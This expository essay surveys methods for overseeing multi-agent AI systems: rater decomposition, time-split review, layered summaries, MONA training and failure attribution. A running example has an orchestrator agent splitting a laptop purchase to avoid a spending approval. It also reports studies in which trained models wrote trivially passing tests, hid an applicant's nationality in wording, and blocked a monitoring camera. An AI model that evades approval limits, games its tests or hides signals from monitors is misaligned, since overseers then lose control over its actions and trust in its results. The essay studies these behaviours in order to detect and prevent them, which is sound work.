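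Unlike people, the agents could weigh the facts well enough once they had them. When the researchers made every agent state everything it knew in the first round, groups running GPT-4.1 went from 3.7% correct to 92.6%. A less drastic procedure raised accuracy from 3.7% to 80.0%. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong, and before voting it summarised the strongest evidence and what was still uncertain. A company could ask its human raters to follow the same steps, but Li and colleagues tested the procedure only on agents, and the experiment with the AI facilitator is a reason to expect a smaller improvement from people.

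### Are the parts easier to judge than the whole?

All of these methods assume that people can answer the questions a judgement is divided into. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, doubt that this will always be true. Writing about AI agents that do safety research, they point out that existing proposals for scalable oversight, including debate between AI systems, assume that one person can answer each part clearly and correctly. But in research, some parts will remain matters of judgement on which experts disagree, such as how much a particular experiment shows.

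Purchasing has such questions too. Suppose the sales team asks for laptops on Monday, hires two more people on Wednesday, and asks for more laptops on Thursday. To decide whether the orders are related, raters must judge what the spending limit is for, and dividing the work among more raters won't answer that question.

Bowkis and colleagues also object that the uncertainties in the parts are connected, and that existing methods have no good way to combine them. They imagine ten research papers that each give evidence that a new model isn't secretly pursuing goals of its own. If all ten rest on the same mistaken assumption, they are worth little more than one. Suppose each study would miss a dangerous model 30% of the time. Ten independent studies would all miss it about six times in a million, but ten studies that fail together would still miss it 30% of the time. Comparing the studies two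 at a time may not reveal the problem, because a group of studies can depend on each other even if every pair is independent.

They reply to the first objection that dividing a task is still useful if people can judge each part more reliably than the whole. That is true, but each part may have to be much easier to judge than the whole. Suppose a rater can judge a whole episode correctly 70% of the time. If the verdict depends on getting two parts right, and mistakes are independent, raters must judge each part correctly more than 84% of the time to improve on that. With ten parts, they must be right about each more than 96.5% of the time. A company that keeps dividing its questions to make them simpler may therefore end up with worse verdicts.

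Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question whether the parts of safety research are easy enough to judge. They suggest testing oversight methods on tasks that an expert can judge easily and a non-expert can't. A company could run such a test on its purchases, with the person who wrote the purchasing policy as the expert. The expert would judge a hundred episodes in full. Some raters would judge the same episodes whole, and others would answer separate questions about them. Comparing both sets of verdicts with the expert's would show whether dividing the work had helped.

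## Dividing the judgement over time

A company can also split a long run by time, with one rater judging Monday's work and another judging Tuesday's. Each rater can read every agent's transcript for the day, including the orchestrator's, and see how the agents interacted. But the rater doesn't see what led up to the day's work or what resulted from it.

### What people judge in a short clip

In the 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues tried showing raters single frames of the robot tasks instead of one- or two-second clips. They would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. Longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. Raters took a while to understand the situation in a short clip, but for longer clips the rating time grew roughly in proportion to the length. The researchers aimed for the shortest clips at which rating time grew this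 way. Even so, the agent trained on human feedback never beat the first level of the game Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of it are confusing.

The 2017 method assumes that people prefer the clip with more reward inside it. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues question this with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. Suppose a crash loses 100 points and a scrape loses 5. No points are lost in the first clip and 5 are lost in the second, so the 2017 assumption favours the first, but most people would probably prefer the second.

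Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far its decisions fell short of the best ones available. If every action has a predictable result, the regret of a clip $\sigma$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V(s_{\text{start}}) - \big(R(\sigma) + V(s_{\text{end}})\big)$$

where $R(\sigma)$ is the reward within the clip and $V(s)$ is the most reward still obtainable from situation $s$. The first car starts at 0 and ends at −100, so its regret is 100. The second starts at −5, because a scrape is the best it can hope for. It loses those 5 points and ends at 0, so its regret is 0.

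To test the idea, the researchers taught people a delivery game, including what each event was worth, and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. Regret predicted the choices better than reward within the clip, with an average penalty of 0.57 against 0.62, where guessing scores 0.69. The improvement was modest, since these penalties correspond to giving the person's actual choice a probability of about 57% and 54%. With about 90 preferences or fewer, assuming regret led to near-optimal driving more often than assuming reward, but with about 180 or more, both assumptions always led to near-optimal driving.

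A rater who judges by regret has to guess what will happen after the clip ends. Regret suits judgements of conduct, because the rater can fault a reckless purchase that happened to turn out well. But the rater must be able to recognise a good decision, which is harder in an unfamiliar field. The two standards agree if both clips start from the same situation and run until the task is finished (again assuming predictable results). The company therefore needs to tell raters which standard to use mainly when it cuts runs into pieces.

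### An order on Monday and another on Thursday

Suppose the sales team's request arrives on Monday, and the orchestrator tells A to order half of the laptops for $6,000. On Thursday it tells B to order the other half, also for $6,000. No agent asks a person for approval. Monday's rater and Thursday's rater each see one order within the limit. On Monday nothing has gone wrong yet, because the orchestrator could still ask for approval before ordering the rest. Both raters approve, so the week's work passes whether the company averages their scores or gives each of them a veto.

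The formula for regret helps to identify what Thursday's rater is missing. Let $V_0$, $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the values of the situation on Monday morning, on Thursday morning and after Thursday's work. Let $R_1$ be the reward between the first two and $R_2$ the reward on Thursday. Then

$$(V_0 - R_1 - V_1) + (V_1 - R_2 - V_2) = V_0 - (R_1 + R_2) - V_2$$

The regrets of the two periods add up to the regret of the whole run, so in principle dividing the judgement over time loses nothing, provided that each rater knows the situation at the start and end of the period well enough to value it. On Thursday morning the situation includes the $6,000 already spent on the same request. The rater needs to know that figure but doesn't need to read Monday's transcripts.

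When raters judge different periods of a run, checkpoints can show them what happened earlier. At each checkpoint, somebody records how things stand, and a rater checks the record before the next period begins. For purchasing, the record could list each open request, the money spent on it so far and any approvals. Thursday's rater would then see spending on one request rise from $6,000 to $12,000. The rater should compare the record with the bank account, because a mistake in the record would mislead everyone who relies on it later. Like dividing the judgement by question, checkpoints won't catch faults that nobody anticipated.

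Checkpoints work best at natural breaks in the work. In *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) contrast the arbitrary clips of the 2017 method with tasks that divide naturally into goals. In one method they describe, a person first checks whether the agent chose the right goal, and corrects individual actions only if it did. The research-paper run that Pilditch and colleagues studied had such breaks, because its sub-agents wrote and reviewed the manuscript over several rounds. A checkpoint after each round would let one rater read a draft, the criticisms of it and the resulting changes together.

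### Summaries of summaries

Someone can also summarise each period of the run, then summarise the summaries, until the account of the whole run is short enough for one person to read. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) tested this approach on novels. The books averaged over 100,000 words, and the versions of GPT-3 that summarised them could read only 2,048 tokens at a time.

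1. A program cut each book into about 200 passages, and the model summarised each one.
2. The program joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group.
3. The process continued until one summary covered the book, usually after two more rounds.

People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the researchers trained the model on both. The raters judged each summary only against the text it summarized, which in the upper layers consisted of other summaries. The researchers estimated that having people read a whole book for each piece of feedback would have cost more than 50 times as much.

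For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries out of 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15% scored 5, but on average its summaries were much worse than those written by people. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than summaries at any single layer, because mistakes built up from layer to layer. A rater in an upper layer could approve a summary that faithfully repeated a mistake from a lower one. Wu and colleagues suggest that letting raters consult the original text might have helped, but the models of the time could not read enough text for this.

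Some mistakes came from missing context. The model summarised a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* as a proposal of marriage when the man was asking for the heroine's hand for a dance. Some details become important only later, such as a clue in a mystery, or matter only in combination, such as small signs of growing resentment.

A split purchase is like this, because each order is unremarkable without the other. Suppose a detail survives each of three layers of summary with probability 0.9. It survives all three with probability

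$$0.9^3 \approx 0.73$$

If the two orders survive independently, a rater who reads only the final summary has a probability of $0.73^2 \approx 0.53$ of seeing both halves of the fault. A 0.9 chance of surviving each layer may be too high for a routine order, since summaries are meant to leave out routine events. If the chance per layer is 0.7, both orders survive only 12% of the time.

The company can tell the summariser never to drop certain facts, such as the total spent on each request. It can also link every statement to the layer below, so that a rater can follow a doubtful claim back to the transcript. Wu and colleagues' design allowed this tracing. But links only help a rater check what the summary includes, and someone still has to read some of the original record to find what the summary left out. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues have since used layered summaries at Anthropic to monitor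 AI that operates computers. They describe the work, reported in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, as early research.

### Reviewing the whole run

A rater who reviews the complete run after it ends can consider Monday's order and Thursday's together, but has difficulty finding the important decisions. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical researcher who returns in the morning to 46 experiments and 166 reports. During the night, the agent cut six families of models down to two and adopted a scoring threshold that discarded partly correct answers. Both choices affect what the results mean, but they are hard to find in hours of output.

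Suh and colleagues asked 14 researchers to review two agent runs each. The runs had taken 84 minutes on average. The researchers reviewed one run with an ordinary chat window and file viewer, and the other with the addition of Atlas, which draws the run as a tree showing what the agent pursued, postponed and ruled out. They had the complete transcript both times, but without the tree they often failed to notice the options the agent had abandoned. They rated how well they could understand the agent's decisions at a median of 3.8 without the tree and 6.0 with it.

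In the laptop case, such a tree might show that the orchestrator considered asking for approval and decided against it. But the study's ratings are participants' impressions, and don't show that participants reached better verdicts. Some participants found the two versions equally useful for deciding whether findings contradicted each other.

Grouping the record by task also helps AI models that monitor agents. For *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), Sun, Yan and colleagues collected real programming sessions in which a user later objected to an agent's decision. They cut each record off before the objection and asked eight models to find the decision. Grouping each demand with the agent's actions and replies raised the score for seven of the eight models, by up to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the best score was only 0.52.

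### Rewarding a step before its results are known

The length of a period can limit both what a rater reads and how much later an effect can occur and still count towards an action's reward in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with everything that follows from it. If splitting the laptop order gets the second half delivered sooner on Thursday, the reward for speed also reinforces Monday's decision to order only half.

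Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose removing that link. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". After each step, an overseer (a person, or a model standing in for one) forecasts how useful the step will be, and training uses this forecast in place of the later rewards. For an action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$, the two methods maximise

$$\text{ordinary: } r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i} r(s_j,a_j)\Big] \qquad \text{MONA: } r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

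Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's forecast. Monday's decision now earns only the value the overseer assigns it on Monday. An overseer who sees no point in buying half the laptops gives that decision no credit, even without suspecting a plan to avoid approval.

The researchers tested MONA in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards.

- **Writing tests, then code.** A Gemini model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass, and its programs did badly on separate, better tests. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.
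- **Loan decisions.** A model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, knowing the nationality gave the right answer every time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in its wording, for instance by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.
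- **Blocking a camera.** A simulated agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera and push in two. In data from the original experiments, Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, found that this happened in 91.5% of runs with ordinary training and in none with MONA.

The forecast must not depend on what actually happens. When the researchers replaced the forecast in the loan task with the result of having a fixed copy of the model finish the job, the hidden signals came back because the agent learned to influence the copy. *RLHS*, the work on how badly people predict consequences, instead shows raters a simulated outcome before they judge. This helps when raters can't foresee the consequences, but it is riskier when an early action can affect how good the outcome looks, as in the loan task.

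MONA gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the Go program, that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They developed MONA for systems much more capable than those of 2025, and don't recommend it for current ones. MONA also depends on the quality of the forecasts. When Heath used a small learned model as the overseer, the best version never blocked the camera but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with exact forecasts. Those training runs were very short, so more training might have closed some of the gap.

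Nor does MONA prevent faults within a single step. If Monday's overseer thinks it sensible to buy half the laptops now so that some of the team can start work, the decision earns credit. On Thursday, handing the rest to B also looks fine to an overseer who doesn't know about Monday. (How to share credit among the agents is a separate question.)

### When events have no single order

Dividing a run by time assumes that its events have one order, but the events in a group of agents form only a partial order. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, gave the standard definition of "happened before" in 1978, for networks of computers. Applied to agents, event $x$ happened before event $y$ if at least one of these is true:

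- The same agent did $x$ and then $y$.
- $x$ is the sending of a message and $y$ is its receipt.
- $x$ happened before some other event that happened before $y$.

Writing a file and reading that version of it is treated like sending and receiving a message. Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. When two agents take ten actions each without any contact, 184,756 different sequences are consistent with the known order of each agent's actions.

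A checkpoint at a fixed clock time can therefore mislead the rater. Suppose C's clock is three minutes behind A's. At 12:01 by A's clock, A places an order and forwards the bill. C pays it a minute later, when C's own clock shows 11:59. If the company cuts each transcript at noon by that agent's clock, the rater sees the payment but not the order. To avoid this, a checkpoint that includes an event must also include everything that happened before it.

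Even a checkpoint that follows this rule can separate concurrent events. Suppose A and B both read that a shared budget has $10,000 left, and each then orders $6,000 of laptops. If the checkpoint falls after A's order but before B's, B's order looks like the one that broke the budget, although B knew no more than A did. The bank may process the two payments in a definite sequence, but that sequence doesn't show what either agent knew.

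A checkpoint works well where the orchestrator waits for all its sub-agents to report. Everything the sub-agents did before reporting happened before the orchestrator's next action, so the rater can judge their work together without putting it in sequence.

### Choosing the length of a period

The table covers a month of 20 working days. It assumes that raters need an hour to read one day's record, plus half an hour at the start of each period to learn the background. It also assumes that the two halves of a split purchase are three working days apart, and that the first half is equally likely to fall on any day of a period.

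| Length of period | Total reading time | Chance that one rater sees both orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 30 hours | 0% |
| 5 days | 22 hours | 40% |
| 10 days | 21 hours | 70% |
| 20 days | 20.5 hours | 85% |

Longer periods take less time in total, because raters learn the background fewer times. But one person has to keep up to 20 hours of material in mind, and the verdict arrives later. Overlapping periods are a compromise. If a new ten-day period starts every five days, some rater always sees both orders, but the raters read almost everything twice. Daily periods with a running total for each request would also catch the split, though only because the company knew to keep that total.

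Farquhar and colleagues advise making each training step small enough for people to evaluate accurately, and too short for an agent to do unacceptable harm. For a company's purchases, the second limit may be a single payment, which is too short to reveal that an order was split. One rater could check large payments before the money leaves the account, and another could read all the orders from each request once the request is complete.

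## Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

When a run fails, developers need to know what to fix. Failure attribution means identifying the agent responsible and the step at which it went wrong, which may come well before the first visible sign of trouble. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that had to count the films that two top-ten lists had in common. One agent fetched a ranking at step 12, another compared the lists at step 16, and at step 19 the team answered five, when the right answer was six. The ranking was correct, but the agent at step 16 had left out the tenth film, *Demon Slayer*, and counted the eleventh instead.

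### Decisive errors

Most research on this problem uses a definition from Who&When, a collection of failed multi-agent runs released in 2025. A decisive error is an action whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Write $Z(\tau) = 1$ if run $\tau$ succeeds and $Z(\tau) = 0$ if it fails. Let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the run that results if someone replaces agent $i$'s action at step $t$ with a correct one and lets the agents carry on from there. The decisive errors of a failed run are

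$$C(\tau) = \{(i,t) : Z(\tau) = 0 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 1\}$$

and the agent and step to blame are

$$(i^*, t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t) \in C(\tau)} t$$

The second formula picks the earliest decisive error. In the film example, the run would have succeeded if someone had corrected the comparison at step 16 or replaced the five with a six at step 19. Choosing the earliest error directs developers to the step where the mistake was first made, instead of to an agent that passed it on.

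The definition describes an experiment that annotators usually can't perform. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* that annotators have no guaranteed correct action to substitute and can't regenerate the rest of the run. Annotators therefore have to imagine both the correct action and how the run would have continued after it.

Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure is slow. Three experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours labelling the 184 failures in Who&When, or about 27 minutes of expert time per failure, and were still uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels.

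### How well AI models find the error

In the original 2025 tests, the best automated methods named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. The figure for steps was hardly better than a crude guess. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that always blaming the first step is right for 16% of runs by automatically assembled teams, but only 2% of runs by hand-designed teams. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore reports scores as the gain over a guess based on position alone.

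Naming the agent that caused a failure is easier than finding the step, because there are fewer agents than steps and a model can name the right agent without identifying what went wrong. In one test in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the right agent in 60% of the runs by hand-designed teams but found the right step in only 7%. A developer who acted on those answers would often have changed the right agent's instructions to fix a step that hadn't caused the failure.

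Scores have since risen a lot. Deng and colleagues' method first works out which steps used the results of earlier ones. It lists suspicious steps, traces where each problem came from and what it affected, and has a model choose the decisive error. With GLM-5.2, it identified the right agent in 72.3% of the Who&When failures and the exact step in 52.7%, the best recent results on that collection.

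The improvement in finding steps comes more from the method than from the newer model. When the researchers gave GLM-5.2 the whole record and asked for the error, it found the exact step only 17.9% of the time. But its answer was within three steps of the labelled error in 68.5% of cases, close to the full method's 71.7%. So a rater could use even this simpler approach's answer as a place to start reading. This saves time on long runs, but many of the Who&When runs have only about ten steps, so reading three steps either side would cover most of the record.

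Models can also be much worse at finding early errors than late ones. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests on one hand-designed team, a model located 52% of the decisive errors in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. Early errors are often bad plans, whose effects take time to appear. So if a model attributes the failure to a late step, a rater should still check the orchestrator's original plan.

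### Does a failure have one cause?

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures have several reasonable explanations. One expert may think the agents should have searched the web first, while another thinks it was fine to start by writing code. These experts will blame different steps even if they agree about what happened.

MP-Bench, built by In and colleagues, is a collection of 289 failed runs. Three experts, each with at least five years' experience in AI, independently judged whether each step was a cause of the failure. They also explained each judgment and wrote what the agent should have done. Of the steps that at least one expert identified as a cause, all three identified 16.2%, two identified 27.8%, and only one identified 56.1%. Pairs of experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases.

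MP-Bench therefore has no single right answer. It ranks steps by how many experts marked them and compares that ranking with one built from several of a model's answers. The score, a measure borrowed from search engines, is 1 for a perfect match. For hand-designed teams, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking. For automatically assembled teams, it scored 0.79, compared with 0.31. Models had seemed bad at failure attribution because the earlier tests accepted only one answer, according to In and colleagues.

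Scoring against a single answer marks some reasonable answers wrong, but it probably doesn't explain all of the poor results. The MP-Bench tests used newer models as well as a more forgiving score, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring. Deng and colleagues' method also later matched more than half of the single labels exactly, which would be unlikely if the experts had chosen more or less arbitrarily among several equally good steps.

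Chen and colleagues keep the single answer but define it differently. Their collection, TraceElephant, has 220 failures from three systems, one of which is a single agent with separate planning and tool-using parts. They blame the step at which failure became inevitable:

$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{every possible continuation after step } t \text{ fails}\}$$

TraceElephant also considers what each agent was supposed to do. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 4, and a checker whose job is to catch such mistakes misses it at step 6. Under Who&When's definition, the agent that invented the fact is at fault, because correcting step 4 would have saved the run. TraceElephant blames the checker, because the team could still have recovered until the checker failed to do its job.

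Yeh and colleagues offer another definition, which allows several steps to share the blame. A step contributes to a failure if it was wrong given what had happened so far, nobody corrected it later, and it helped cause the failure, even if correcting it alone would not have saved the run. This matters when a run contains two independent mistakes, each enough to ruin the result. Correcting one would leave the other, so by Who&When's formula the run may have no decisive error.

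### Who caused the split purchase?

Suppose the orchestrator splits the $12,000 laptop request at step 1, A orders its half at step 2, B orders the other half at step 3, and C pays the two bills at steps 4 and 5. The orchestrator, A or B could have prevented the breach by asking a person to approve the whole purchase before acting, and C could have prevented it by asking before the second payment.

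| Definition | What the rater asks | Answer for the laptops |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When | What was the earliest action whose correction would have prevented the breach? | The orchestrator's split |
| TraceElephant | When did the breach become inevitable, given each agent's job? | The orchestrator's split, or C's second payment if C had to add up related bills |
| Yeh and colleagues | Which actions were wrong at the time, stayed uncorrected and contributed? | Probably only the orchestrator's split |
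| MP-Bench | Which steps does each expert think caused the failure? | A list of steps, ranked by number of experts |

Raters need to know each agent's duties before they can apply TraceElephant's definition, because the answer can change even if every agent does the same things. If the company told C to add up all the bills from one request, C missed a fault it was supposed to catch. If C's only job was to match bills to orders, nobody after the orchestrator was responsible for noticing the split.

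Preventing a breach is also different from being at fault for it. A and B each received an instruction to buy $6,000 of laptops, and neither knew about the other. Their orders count as decisive under Who&When's formula, which considers only whether a different action would have changed the result. Penalising A for its order could teach it to ask for approval of every small purchase. A company should therefore ask raters two questions: which changes would have prevented the breach, and which agents acted wrongly given what they knew? The answers may differ, because the cheapest fix could be to have C add up the bills, even though C did nothing wrong. (How to divide the credit or blame in numbers is a separate problem.)

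In some joint faults, no single agent makes a decisive error. In the overloaded job queue described earlier, many agents were sending requests several times a second. Slowing down one of them would probably have left the queue overloaded, so no single agent counts as the cause under the formula. A rater who named one agent would have to pick it arbitrarily. The fix is to limit how often every agent may send requests.

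Failures are also hard to attribute when agents act simultaneously. MP-Bench and TraceElephant assume that exactly one agent acts at each step. But in the earlier example of a shared budget, A and B overspent together without knowing about each other's orders. Cancelling either order would have kept the team within budget, so blaming the earliest error means blaming whichever order the log lists first.

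### Why the agreement figures can't be compared

Before discussing the uncertain cases, TraceElephant's annotators reached an agreement of 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step. This sounds much better than MP-Bench's disagreement of up to 60%, but the figures measure different things. TraceElephant uses Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is how much the annotators disagreed and $D_e$ is how much they would have disagreed by chance. An alpha of 0.64 means that they disagreed 36% as much as chance would predict. It doesn't mean that they agreed on 64% of the runs.

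The annotators also had different tasks. Suppose one expert marks steps 3 and 7, and another marks steps 3 and 12. They disagree about two of the three marked steps, but they would give the same answer if asked only for the earliest one. MP-Bench counts such disagreements, while TraceElephant had annotators mark one step per run. Who&When's 15% to 30% is how often experts doubted their own labels, and an expert can be confident in a label and still disagree with a colleague.

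The instructions also differed. In and colleagues deliberately gave their experts no guidance on what a correct run should look like, while Chen and colleagues had a rule for when to blame a checker instead of the agent it was checking. A shared rule like this should increase agreement, but it may not identify the most useful thing to fix. If a company tells all its raters to blame the orchestrator whenever they are unsure, they will agree more often without understanding the failures any better.

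### Missing inputs and re-running

Better records can settle some disagreements. Who&When includes the agents' outputs but not all of their inputs, and Chen and colleagues judge that this makes at least 21% of its failures impossible to attribute reliably. In the laptop case, a log of outputs might show B's order without the instruction that led to it.

Researchers used TraceElephant to test the effect of hiding parts of the record from a model that could search through it. The metadata includes the task instructions and a description of how the system works.

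| What the model could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No agent inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Access to the full record raised accuracy in identifying the faulty step by 13 percentage points, a relative gain of 76%. Inputs matter more for finding the step than for finding the agent because they show whether an agent introduced a mistake or received it from an earlier step. The test used models, so it doesn't show how much human raters would gain, but human raters face the same ambiguity when the inputs are missing.

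A more direct way to test a suspected cause is to correct it and run the system again. TraceElephant includes working copies of its systems for this purpose. In one experiment, a model proposed possible errors from the record, then re-ran the system from those points to check them. This raised accuracy in identifying the step from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more of the 220 failures, and accuracy in identifying the agent from 65.9% to 66.7%. In these tests, the model was given the correct answer to each task. Without those answers, re-running raised accuracy on the step only from 26.1% to 27.6%.

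The gain may be small because the system re-ran only single steps, and because one re-run is weak evidence. Agents make random choices, so a failed task may succeed the next time with nothing corrected. If this happens 30% of the time, a single success after a correction proves little. But if the company runs the task 20 times with the correction and 20 times without it, and gets 16 successes with it and 6 without, the correction very probably helped. The agents also need a simulated supplier and bank, or they will buy more laptops in each test.

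Running the task can also show that the agents weren't at fault, as with the faulty airline tasks in τ-Bench. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026) tested whether models could tell an agent's failure from a defect in its task. The best model, which could run code, agreed with human judgements almost as well as people agree with each other. But running code helped some models more than others, and weaker models tended to mistake the agent's failures for defects in the task.

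### Failures with a known cause

Researchers can avoid arguing about the cause of a failure by creating the failure themselves. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Who&When Pro*, do this as follows:

1. They take a run that succeeded and replay it exactly up to a chosen step.
2. They add an instruction to the agent's prompt that makes it commit an error at that step.
3. They let the run continue without the added instruction, and use it if it fails.

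The successful run shows what would have happened without the error, so nobody has to imagine it. The collection has 12,326 failed runs involving text, images or video. Its published description lists 17 kinds of error, including three coordination errors: bad delegation, failed communication and relying too much on other agents.

Models do much better on these failures. Deng and colleagues' method found the right agent in 85.4% of the 300 text runs they tested and the right step in 80.3%. Jin and colleagues' method found the right step in 91% of runs from Who&When Pro after training on other runs from the same collection. It found the right step in only 27% to 45% of the failures in Who&When and TraceElephant after training on a different collection. The training data will explain some of that difference, but inserted errors also seem easier to recognise.

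In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) studied the only two text systems in Who&When Pro that record the agents' reasoning. They trained a simple program to score the words of each step without comparing them to any other step. From the reasoning alone, the program picked the faulty step in all 311 runs of one system and in 95% of the 3,276 runs of the other. It could not have checked whether a claim contradicted something earlier in the run, so it must have recognised how inserted errors are worded.

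The system with 311 runs had an even simpler clue. The agent's recorded reasoning stopped after the inserted error, so blaming the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. Small models trained on these runs learned to depend on this pattern. They scored almost perfectly, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps. Models without this training lost at most 9 points.

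A company could therefore choose the wrong tool if it tested only on inserted errors. Xu and Gao compared a similar word-scoring program with GPT-4.1 on another collection, AFTraj, which contains both inserted errors and failures that agents produced on their own.

| Failures tested | Word-scoring program | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 108 inserted errors | 65.7% | 48.1% |
| 55 natural failures | 20.0% | 54.5% |
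| All 163 | 50.3% | 50.3% |

The overall scores are identical, but GPT-4.1 is far better on the natural failures. The type of task could explain part of this difference, because all the coding failures had inserted errors while most of the natural failures came from other tasks. *LongRCA Bench* uses 1,140 natural failures from long runs instead of inserted errors, but someone then has to decide what caused each failure.

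Even without the giveaways, these failures would differ from real ones. Who&When Pro starts from tasks that the agents can do and adds one error by one agent, so each failure has a decisive error by design. Real agents also fail because a task is too hard for them or because several small mistakes build up. A split purchase can result from an orchestrator working as it normally does, with no step that looks out of place. A company testing whether its raters or models can find the causes of joint faults should include such cases and accept "no single agent" as an answer.

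## Turning a verdict on the team into feedback for each agent

Suppose raters have read a linked episode in full and given the team one score. Training adjusts each agent's behaviour, so the company must decide what feedback to give each agent. It can give every agent the team's score, or it can work out how much each one contributed, which researchers call credit assignment.

### One score for the team or one for each agent

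A shared score gives every agent the right goal, but it is noisy. Suppose ten agents each answer a different customer's email, and the quality of each agent's replies varies with a standard deviation of 2 points. If one agent makes its replies 1 point better, the team's total also rises by 1 point, but that total has a standard deviation of $2\sqrt{10} \approx 6.3$ points, mostly because of the other nine agents. Detecting the improvement from the total therefore takes ten times as many emails as detecting it equally well from the agent's own scores.

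A separate score for each agent is clearer but can reward an agent for choices that make the overall result worse. In the earlier docking-station example, Agent A saved 5 minutes of its own time by not checking the laptops, but the company as a whole lost 7 minutes.

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, gave names to the two properties that a good score needs. Write $a_i$ for agent $i$'s action, $a_{-i}$ for the actions of all the others, $G$ for the value of the team's work and $g_i$ for agent $i$'s score. The score is factored if, whenever agent $i$ alone changes what it does, its score rises exactly when the team's value rises:

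$$g_i(a_i', a_{-i}) > g_i(a_i, a_{-i}) \iff G(a_i', a_{-i}) > G(a_i, a_{-i})$$

Learnability measures how much of the variation in an agent's score is its own doing:

$$\text{learnability} = \frac{\text{typical change in } g_i \text{ when agent } i \text{ acts differently}}{\text{typical change in } g_i \text{ when the others act differently}}$$

The team's total is always factored. But when ten agents answer emails, the total's learnability for each agent is only about 1/3, because the combined contribution of the other nine varies three times as much as one agent's. Agent A's working time is highly learnable but isn't factored.

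A company can also mix the two kinds of score. If A's score is a weighted average of its own minutes and everyone's minutes, A learns to check the laptops only if everyone's minutes carry more than 5/12 (about 42%) of the weight. The company would have to know how much trouble the adapters cause to set that weight, and the right weight will be different for the next problem.

### Difference rewards

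Wolpert and Tumer's work led to a score that is factored and usually more learnable than the team's total. The difference reward compares what the team achieved with what it would have achieved without agent $i$:

$$D_i = G(\text{all}) - G(\text{all without } i)$$

The second term is the same whatever agent $i$ does. So if the agent changes its action, its difference reward and the team's value change by the same amount, which makes the score factored. The subtraction also removes whatever the others would have achieved anyway. In the email example, the nine other replies cancel out, and each agent's difference reward is the value of its own reply.

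Neither of the two robots carrying a table can move it alone, so the second term is zero and each robot's difference reward equals the team's score. This reward is still better than the separate ratings described earlier, which couldn't distinguish a perfect team from a useless one.

Now suppose that Agents 1 and 2 each write half of a report and Agent 3 proofreads it. Half a report is worth 3 points. The two halves together are worth 9, because each makes the other more useful. Proofreading adds 1 point to any text and is worth nothing without one. Write $v(12)$ for the value of the work that Agents 1 and 2 would do together, and so on:

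- $v(1) = v(2) = 3$ and $v(3) = 0$
- $v(12) = 9$ and $v(13) = v(23) = 4$
- $v(123) = 10$

Agent 1's difference reward is $v(123) - v(23) = 10 - 4 = 6$. Agent 2 also gets 6, and Agent 3 gets $10 - 9 = 1$. The three rewards add up to 13, although the team produced only 10 points of value. The 3 extra points are the benefit of having both halves, which disappears if either writer is missing, so both writers get credit for it. This does no harm in training, because the rewards don't have to add up to the team's total.

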